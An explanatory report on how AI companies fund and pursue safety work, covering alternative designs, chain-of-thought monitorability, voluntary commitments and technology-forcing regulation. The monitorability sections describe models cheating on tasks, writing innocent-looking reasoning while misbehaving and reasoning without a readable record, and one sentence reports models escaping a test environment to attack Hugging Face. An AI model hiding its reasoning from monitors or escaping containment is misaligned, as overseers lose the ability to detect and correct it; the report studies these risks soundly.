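The best-known figure for safety staff is Olson's rough estimate. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Team sizes vary widely, with reports putting xAI's at two or three people and OpenAI's at around 200. The summary also notes that the count doesn't define a safety job, so it could include alignment researchers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses, or policy specialists.

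*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that there are 620 full-time technical safety researchers across all organizations. For companies, the estimate is based partly on team sizes inferred from published research. It leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety.

The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople. If a third of the staff were researchers, including all of the safety staff, safety would make up about 10% of research staff. Hiring has grown fastest in sales. Denain and Hutcheson found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in the year to March 2026, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. They give no separate figure for safety jobs.

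Anthropic's 6% for one week in July is the only figure a frontier company has published for safety's share of computing power. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, and the July week was typical, safety would have received just under $600 million that quarter. The true amount is lower, perhaps much lower, because a large part of the total pays for running models for customers.

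OpenAI, Google and xAI have published no comparable split, although in 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to one kind of safety research. Neither they nor Anthropic publish a regular count of their safety staff. Outsiders can therefore estimate what Anthropic spent in one week, but can only guess at the rest.

A company could also spend a lot on safety but only on the kind of model it already sells. The table above has one row for work on a different kind of system, "safety by design", with two papers. Checking who pays for particular alternatives helps show whether companies are looking for safer ways to build AI.

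### AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals. He calls the design Scientist AI, and in 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. Companies train chatbots first to imitate human writing and then to earn rewards for good answers. Bengio argues that either step can produce a model with aims of its own, such as pleasing its users or avoiding shutdown. A Scientist AI would look for theories to explain what it observes and give each one a probability.

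One use is as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do. Suppose that an AI agent in a laboratory proposes heating a mixture. The theory that fits the data best has a probability of 90% and implies a 0.1% chance of an explosion. A rival theory has a probability of 10% and implies a 30% chance. A system that trusted only its favorite theory would report a risk of 0.1%. A Scientist AI would average over both:

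P(explosion) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031

If the laboratory accepts risks of up to 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. The system only has to establish that a dangerous theory is still plausible, not which theory is right.

The design gives up agency, so a pure predictor can't book a flight or repair a program by itself, and customers increasingly want AI that can. Anyone can also turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve some goal and carrying it out. The design therefore removes the danger from a model's own aims but not the danger from the people who use it. A guardrail also has to understand roughly as much as the agent it checks, or it will miss the cleverer plans, so building a useful one may cost nearly as much as building a frontier model.

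LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about seven hours.

Frontier AI companies have taken the opposite approach. Denain and Hutcheson describe Anthropic job advertisements for a team that builds highly realistic settings in which to train agents on long tasks. The companies have adopted part of the guardrail idea by using AI to check AI, but the checker is usually another model of the same kind, with whatever aims its training gave it.

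### AI with mathematical guarantees

Engineers can sometimes prove that a design will never fail in a particular way. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of risky research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a program that aims to provide such proofs for AI. The approach requires a mathematical model of the part of the world where the AI will act, a precise statement of what must never happen there, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's actions will never cause it. Nobody has to understand how the AI works internally, because the proof is about its actions.

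For an AI that controls an electric heater, the statement might be that no surface may ever exceed 60°C. Suppose a surface warms by at most 1°C a minute while the power is on, and the system checks the temperature every five minutes. Keeping the power off whenever a check shows 55°C or more then guarantees safety, whatever else the AI decides, because a surface below 55°C at one check will be below 60°C at the next.

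The proof assumes that the surface stops warming the moment the power goes off. If the metal keeps warming for another minute, it can reach nearly 61°C. The proof is valid, but its model of the heater is too simple. The main difficulty with this approach is making the model accurate enough. Physicists can write a good model of a heater, and perhaps of an electricity grid, but nobody has a model of society that would show which chatbot answers eventually lead to harm. A company that insisted on guarantees would have to stop selling general-purpose assistants, or guarantee only small parts of what they do.

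That helps explain why companies have left most of this work to public funders. A proof about a narrow system adds little to a general chatbot. Formal proofs also belong to safety by design, an area where Delaney and colleagues expected companies' incentives to stay weak.

### Models built to be interpretable

Companies publish a lot of interpretability research, but most of it studies ordinary models after training. Like a better thermometer in the heater example, this work is useful for safety without changing how anyone builds the thing being measured. The alternative is to build models whose inner workings people can follow from the start.

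Companies have tried, on a small scale, to build models that are easier to understand. In 2022 Anthropic researchers changed one mathematical function inside a language model so that more of its artificial neurons would each respond to a single recognizable idea. The model performed about as well as before, but the researchers suspected that the change had made some ideas easier to find by hiding others. In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained small models with nearly all of their internal connections set to zero. They could then trace how a model did a simple task, such as ending a quotation with the right quotation mark, through a handful of the remaining connections.

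The researchers who ran the second experiment also estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. At that rate, a model that now costs $100 million to train would cost at least $10 billion. No company would switch at that price, whatever share of the harm it could plausibly be made to bear, but a small model may be worth paying for if it helps researchers understand larger ones.

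The companies paid for both experiments themselves. Venture capitalists have also funded a start-up, Guide Labs, to build interpretable language models, which could appeal to customers who have to justify their decisions. Regulation might increase demand for these models. Delaney and colleagues point out that many governments were considering rules that would require AI to explain important decisions.

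### Keeping written reasoning readable

AI companies were already building models with readable reasoning, largely by accident. In *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that a language model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single step of computation. To solve a hard problem, it writes down an intermediate result, reads it back and continues. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. If a model plans to cheat on a difficult task, some of the plan will often appear in the text, where a person or another AI can read it.

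*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, proposes a way to measure how well monitoring works. The score is the share of bad behavior that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent behavior that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad cases and wrongly flags 20% of the innocent ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything catches all the bad behavior but scores 1 × 0 = 0.

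Keeping models' reasoning readable means giving up some ways of improving them. Writing out reasoning is slow, and a model that does more of its thinking internally can be faster or more capable. Companies also have to avoid rewarding models for reasoning that looks good, because a model might learn to write innocent-looking text while still misbehaving. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with endorsers from several AI companies, warned that readability may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

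OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by earning rewards. When it discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several released models, it disclosed the mistake publicly and reported no clear loss of readability. Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and concluded that it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI also released most of its test data for measuring monitorability, along with the code for the score, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

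Results in early 2026 were encouraging. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that models were poor at controlling what they wrote while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything.

At the start of September, The Information reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with a new architecture. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) describes researchers' worries about the reported technique, "recurrent depth", in which a model passes its work through the same internal layers several times before writing anything, so it can think for longer without leaving a record. According to Kahn, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the company is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out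 that Pachocki co-wrote the position paper in which researchers had asked developers to protect that interpretability.

AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model AISI had tested before got beyond about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and solving mathematics problems this way doesn't prove that a model can plan a cyberattack without writing down its reasoning. But the results do mean that a monitor may miss reasoning that earlier models had to write down.

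Recent models are also better at leaving out particular content when AISI tells them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do so in normal use. The full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated in May.

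OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives reasons to expect this to continue. The researchers measured what models can do without written reasoning and how well models can control what they write when they reason. Models reason better without writing if they start from a base model that predicts text more accurately, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models' written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

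One defense of OpenAI is that it never chose to make its models' reasoning harder to read. If models that predict text better have less need to reason in writing, then any company that improves its models will lose some readability, and can avoid this only by no longer improving them. draganover (2026) collects evidence for this link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks every frontier AI company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

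This defense is only partly convincing. A jump from 6 minutes to 40 is large for gradual progress, and companies choose their architectures. If the reports about Astra are right, OpenAI adopted a design that makes monitoring harder while relying on monitoring for safety. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* makes this criticism in detail and points out that key evidence in Astra's system card that the model is well behaved comes from reading its reasoning, which the model now needs less.

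OpenAI has disclosed the problem. The system card has more than 25 pages on monitorability, and OpenAI produced the November study. Some of this openness is not voluntary because, according to Constantin, the European Union's code of practice for AI makes this kind of report a filing to regulators. So far OpenAI has kept up the practices that require little sacrifice, such as measuring readability and not grading the reasoning, but it has apparently given up some readability to get a better model.

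Pachocki has warned against a race toward AI models that nobody can monitor, and *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. The race models would predict this position from someone who wants to preserve readability but expects rivals to drop it. A company might also take this position if it wanted credit for caution without bearing the burden alone.

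There may be cheaper ways to stay on the path. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. The measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about what the model will say:

I(reasoning; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | reasoning)

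H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. If a model says yes and no equally often, H(answer) is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit if the reasoning always reveals the answer in advance, because it removes all that uncertainty, and 0 if the reasoning reveals nothing about the answer. The extra training made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to read. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that hadn't been altered in this way. The method doesn't train a model against a monitor, so it doesn't directly teach the model to fool one.

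If the method works on frontier models, companies might be able to keep reasoning readable with some extra training, without giving up a better architecture. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that outsiders track the result through public indicators for five conditions that monitoring needs. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest failure shows where monitoring first broke down.

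### Exploring a path and taking it

Secrecy makes it hard to know how much companies explore other ways of building AI. A team at Google, for example, could be working on mathematical guarantees of safety without publishing anything. But companies can't easily hide which approach they have chosen, because people can see what they sell. The frontier AI companies mainly sell general-purpose models that increasingly act as agents. None has replaced these models with a pure predictor, a system with proofs of safety or a model built to be interpretable.

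Journalists, donors and regulators were already watching AI during most of these years, so this record also doesn't show what companies do without any pressure. Some of their small experiments may have been a response to that attention, and it seems unlikely that the companies would have explored more without it.

Weak incentives could explain why companies turn down Scientist AI or mathematical guarantees, but even a company willing to pay for safety might doubt that these will work for general-purpose systems, as many independent researchers do. Written reasoning is a better test of incentives because companies already had it and knew that it helped them catch misbehavior, yet OpenAI still released Astra.

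## Voluntary safety commitments when rivals, investors and governments want speed

Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI will keep its models' reasoning interpretable is a voluntary commitment, which nobody outside the company can enforce. AI companies have made many such commitments while under pressure to move faster. When a rival releases a better model, a cautious company can lose customers and its lead. Investors expect the rapid growth they paid for. Large customers, including governments, can switch to a supplier with fewer restrictions. Governments can also put economic growth and national competitiveness ahead of safety rules.

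This kind of pressure makes safe choices more expensive, so it works against the external pressure described so far. In the earlier example, the heater company switches to safer radiators only if it bears more than 90% of the harm. Suppose switching would also lose it a customer worth $10 million, because radiators warm a room too slowly. The threshold would rise to 110%, so the company would keep selling its usual heaters even if it had to pay for all the fire damage.

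### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, called Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on this problem, spread over four years.

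In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said OpenAI's leaders also routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

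The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could have given the team very little compute without clearly breaking it. It covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose this was 100 units and OpenAI spent the promised 20 evenly over four years, or 5 a year. If OpenAI's total compute started at 100 units a year and doubled annually, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. OpenAI also gave no schedule. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect equal yearly amounts or most of the compute in the final year.

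OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company toward that commitment. The four years end in July 2027, so on the loosest reading OpenAI could still keep its promise, though outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders were Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources told Kahn that the team's trouble getting compute then grew worse, while another said the trouble had existed from the start. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI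 disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and his sources were anonymous, but Leike's posts support their main claim. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised Leike in reply that they would keep improving the company's safety work to match each new model. The approach they described emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones. Testing also helps a company sell its next model, so this change moved OpenAI's safety research closer to what a company would fund for commercial reasons.

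### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment was to pause if the safeguards its models required weren't ready. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one required. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and theft to a standard called ASL-3.

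Anthropic intended the threat of a pause to influence its research. It wrote in its 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, that the system "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", because solving them would allow it to train larger models. This seems to have worked at least once. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with leading it to develop more accurate classifiers, AI filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. It put the ASL-3 safeguards into use in May 2025. The evidence is the company's own account, but the requirement did come before the work.

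On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with its replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | A "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
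| Pausing | If a model in training is as capable as one that needs ASL-3 security, "we will pause training until we have implemented" it | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched |
| Plans for future safeguards | Stricter standards for more capable models, mostly still undefined | Published goals that are "not hard commitments" |

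Both conditions for a delay apply only to models powerful enough to speed up research dramatically, for instance by compressing two years of AI progress into one. If rivals are close behind and even one of them lacks strong safeguards, neither condition is met, so Anthropic has not promised to delay.

The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection.

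Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company cannot control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. The race models described earlier give conflicting predictions about whether rivals would respond to one company's slowdown by speeding up or slowing down.

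Anthropic gave other reasons too. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would persuade governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could not show that the risk was low, but the results were not strong enough to show that it was high. By the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available. Governments moved slowly, and some of the safeguards for later models looked impossible for one company to build. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

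Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into a very costly pause.

Critics replied that Anthropic had let people believe it had made a stronger promise. In the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees explaining more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Others argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time, and that Anthropic's leaders stood to become very rich when it listed on the stock market. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered that people should expect a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He accepted that there was probably some truth in the complaints about broken promises, but had seen few specifics about who promised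 what.

Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new requirement for public risk reports but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without fixed limits gradually accepts more danger. Williams and Freund initially reacted negatively but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise the company wouldn't follow. They still worry that other companies will weaken their policies without becoming more open in return.

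The rewrite changed what Anthropic has to achieve more clearly than what it studies. Security against state attackers went from a requirement for future models to a recommendation for the industry, yet the new goals include "moonshot" research projects on that kind of security. Anthropic can now miss these goals without having to stop training, so the projects may be easier to postpone when the company needs the same engineers for a product. Williams and Freund suggested setting a minimum number of staff or amount of money for the safety goals, which would have constrained the research agenda directly.

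### Investors and OpenAI's preparedness team

Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. Engadget suggested that the company's ethics might be becoming less clear-cut as its value rose. A company worth that much has more to lose from a pause, but there is no public evidence that investors asked for the change.

The link to investors is more direct in reports about OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. According to Constantin's account of the report (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026), the company called this streamlining before a stock-market listing. The team was disbanded weeks after OpenAI's models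 escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web. The publication admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

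According to both accounts, separate senior staff are responsible for separate risks, but the accounts differ on whether a preparedness team still exists. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now sees all the risks together. That could matter if a danger involves several kinds of risk, although a head of safety who receives all the reports could also notice it. Neither account includes the number of researchers or the amount of compute before and after the change, so they don't show whether OpenAI now does less research on catastrophic risks.

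### The Pentagon's penalty for restrictions on use

The US government has gone further than asking for speed and penalized a company for restricting how its models could be used. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a court opinion. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such terms, and the company refused two days later. In March he declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

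Hegseth made his demand on the day Anthropic published its new scaling policy, and Engadget presented the two events together. The shared date is weak evidence of a connection. The scaling policy deals with catastrophic risks and doesn't contain the two restrictions Hegseth wanted removed, and Anthropic kept those restrictions.

The courts have disagreed about the penalty. In August a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision 2–1. Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military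 operations.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands until the court decides.

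The documented effects of the designation are on contracts. Anthropic says it has cost the company billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation ahead of its stock-market listing. The losses could spread beyond the Pentagon, because lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

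No public evidence shows that Anthropic or a rival started, stopped or cut a line of research because of the dispute. An effect is plausible, since lost revenue leaves less money for research and other companies may now hesitate to develop limits that a military customer cannot switch off. But restrictions on use are mostly contract terms, which a company can add or remove without changing what its researchers study.

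### Which promises companies kept

Anthropic's refusal is also the clearest case of a company keeping a voluntary commitment despite severe consequences. The commitment banned a particular use, which is easier to monitor than a promise about research. The Pentagon could read the ban in the contract, and employees and journalists would have noticed if Anthropic had dropped it. OpenAI, by contrast, could underfund a research team for months before anyone outside the company knew.

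Anthropic has also kept some promises about safety work. It still applies the ASL-3 safeguards, and Williams and Freund found that the rewrite did not lower any existing protection. The new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. Anthropic published the first with the policy in February, and its list of reports shows another on August 14, just inside the deadline. But it has revised the policy four more times since February, so the new promises may not last long.

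OpenAI made a commitment that is easier to check when it announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by AISI, because the recipient would know if the money failed to arrive. In *Advancing independent research*, OpenAI accepted that no single organization can make advanced AI safe. The grant is small, though, and would pay for about 13 hours of the company's research compute, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its 2024 spending.

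Apart from the limits on military use, the promises that companies kept required fairly small sacrifices. Anthropic described the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable. It gave up its promise to pause before finding out how much it would lose by keeping it, so nobody knows whether it would have paused. It could still slow down without the promise, and in November 2026 it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The classifiers are the best sign that a promise changed what a company did, because Anthropic says it built them to meet a standard it had set in advance.

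Voluntary policies can also spread through competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted one. Rivals can copy a weaker policy just as easily, which is why Williams and Freund worry about the rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

A more precise promise would at least let outsiders see when a company broke it. If OpenAI had pledged Leike's team 20% of the compute it used each quarter, with an outside auditor to measure it, the public could have learned of a shortfall within months. The auditor could not have forced OpenAI to provide the compute, but the team could have cited a published figure when asking for it.

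## Rules that demanded cleaner technology before it existed

Unlike a voluntary promise, a law still binds a company when complying becomes expensive. Some laws set technology-forcing standards, which are requirements that no existing technology can meet when the law passes, so companies have to invent something that can or stop selling. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which applied to cars.

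The heater company from the earlier model shows why such a rule can work where liability fails. Under liability alone, the company switches to safer radiators only if it bears more than 90% of the harm. If a law bans the usual heaters in five years, those heaters will earn nothing after that date, while radiators will earn 55 − 10a (in millions of dollars). Radiator earnings are positive for any share a of the harm, so the company switches even if it pays for none of the fire damage.

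The company could also gamble that lawmakers will postpone the ban. Suppose it bears a quarter of the harm, so the usual heaters bring in $85 million and radiators $52.5 million.

| | The ban takes effect | Lawmakers postpone it |
|---|---|---|
| The company prepares | $52.5 million | $70 million ($85 million minus $15 million for the unneeded switch) |
| The company does not prepare | $0 | $85 million |

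A company does better by not preparing only if the chance of postponement is above about 78%. But if no company prepares, lawmakers must either postpone the ban or leave people without heaters. Companies can therefore make postponement very likely by not preparing, as long as all of them hold off.

### The Clean Air Act of 1970

In the 1960s carmakers met California's first limits on exhaust by adjusting their engines, and some thought that was enough. In January 1969 Chrysler's director of emission control, Charles Heinen, presented a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?". *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) recounts that Heinen doubted exhaust was much of a health problem and estimated that developing further controls would cost the country $10 billion.

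In the 1970 Clean Air Act, Congress required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 cars. Cars of the 1976 model year also had to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, than 1971 cars. The law set limits in grams per mile and let companies meet them with any technology.

The car industry predicted severe disruption. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, said the requirement "could prevent continued production of automobiles", as quoted in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007). Henry Ford II said the timetable would require "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations", according to Time's *Environment*.

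The Act's one exception let the head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits, but only for one year and only under certain conditions, as EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) explains. The carmakers applied for the extra year, and the final deadline began to slip.

| Date | Decision | Deadline for the full cuts |
|---|---|---|
| December 1970 | Congress passes the Act | 1975 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, 1976 for nitrogen oxides |
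| 1972 | EPA refuses a delay, calling the technology "probably adequate" | Unchanged |
| April 1973 | After a court sends the question back, EPA grants one year but sets interim limits for 1975 | 1976 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide |
| By early 1975 | Carmakers have received a second reprieve | 1977 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, 1978 for nitrogen oxides |
| August 1977 | Congress amends the Act and loosens the final limit on nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for the other two |

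The interim limits kept pressure on carmakers while the final deadline slipped. They complained that even these limits were too strict, but they introduced the catalytic converter on 1975 models to meet them. According to the Congressional Record, this achieved 83% of the final goal.

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe that contains a ceramic or similar support coated with metals such as platinum. As hot exhaust flows over the metals, carbon monoxide turns into carbon dioxide, and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. The three-way converter, which became common in 1981, also breaks nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. This type works only if the engine burns a precise mixture of fuel and air, so carmakers had to add sensors and electronic controls.

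Lead in gasoline ruined the metals in the converter, so oil companies had to sell unleaded fuel. According to a White House (1975) memo, EPA recommended changes to the timetable because it worried that converters gave off sulfuric acid.

Iacocca's prediction was wrong. EPA later estimated that the full 90% cut added about $746 to the cost of a car, and the limits kept tightening. Johnson calculates that the limit on nitrogen oxides fell by about 98% between 1975 and the mid-2000s. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

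### Suppliers with an interest in strict limits

Engelhard, which made catalysts, and Corning, which made the ceramic supports, helped carmakers develop the converter, and both could sell more if the limits stayed strict. According to *The auto pollution muddle* (White, 1973), makers of pollution-control equipment also took part in the hearings and lobbying before EPA's 1973 decision. Regulators could therefore hear from companies that knew the technology and had the opposite interest from the carmakers.

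This was especially useful because the carmakers could not share their research on emissions. They had settled a lawsuit over an alleged agreement to hold back clean technology, and the settlement barred such sharing. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the result as an information vacuum, which EPA had to fill with its own hearings and technical assessments.

The carmakers also tried different solutions. Honda and Chrysler introduced engines that burned fuel more cleanly, while Ford and General Motors (GM) developed converters with different designs. Because the law specified only the result, EPA did not have to guess which solution would work best.

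The catalytic converter was a big change for carmakers, who had wanted to keep adjusting their engines and had little experience with catalysts. But developing it was still safety research on the existing product, because the cars still had gasoline engines. A standard that allows any technology gives companies no reason to take an alternative development path if they can meet it by adding a part.

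### What the patents show

Lee and colleagues collected 2,098 US patents on emission control that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. They searched by patent class and keyword, then read the summaries to remove unrelated inventions, such as catalysts for power plants. About 55% of the patents belonged to suppliers and the rest to carmakers.

They measured the rules' strictness by the estimated cost of the emission-control equipment that cars needed. They divided the years into seven periods and checked whether higher costs were followed by more patents in each, after allowing for the total number of car patents. They found a clear positive link only in 1970–73 and 1990–93, which match the two laws that demanded the largest cuts. The link was much stronger in the first period (a coefficient of 0.061, against 0.003), and it held for both carmakers and suppliers.

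Patenting fell from the mid-1970s, as the deadlines slipped, and stayed below 50 patents a year until the late 1980s. The delays may explain the decline, but Lee and colleagues also suggest that the industry had already worked out the three-way converter and mainly had to perfect it.

The study's data start in the year of the Act, so they can't show whether emission patents were already rising. The study also assumes that equipment costs did not change between 1970 and 1972, which leaves little variation for estimating the large first coefficient. The overall pattern is more convincing than either number, because a steady improvement in technology would not make patents rise after one strict law, fall for a decade and rise again around the next.

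The later version of the study, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), concludes that the 1970 law temporarily made American companies more innovative in this field than foreign companies selling in the same market.

### The same carmakers and the airbag

Carmakers faced a second technology-forcing rule in the same years, with a very different result. In 1970 the federal road safety agency ordered them to protect people in the front seats by July 1973 with equipment that worked without any action on their part, which in practice meant airbags. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, compare the two cases.

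GM fitted airbags to 1,000 test cars in 1973 and then offered them as an option, but gave up after selling only about 10,000 by 1976. The agency had meanwhile accepted a cheaper alternative, a device that stopped a car from starting until people fastened their seat belts. In 1988 Chrysler became the first American carmaker to make airbags standard in all its domestic cars. By then customers were more willing to pay for safety.

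The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave attribute the difference to how credible each agency's deadlines were. The EPA needed an act of Congress for any long delay, while the road safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had more to gain by resisting the safety agency. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso think Gerard and Lave give too little weight to how hard it was to turn an early airbag into a reliable product.

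They also counted 6,357 car safety patents and found that companies applied for more when the rules required more expensive equipment. The rules seem to have stimulated research, even though airbags took another 15 years to become common. However, the number of patents or papers doesn't measure whether people are safer.

### Mandates and tradable permits

Researchers tend to work on whatever a rule rewards. Suppose the law requires a coal power plant to remove 90% of the sulfur dioxide from its chimney gas with a device called a scrubber. The plant's owner gains nothing extra from a new scrubber that removes 95%, but saves money with one that removes 90% using half the electricity.

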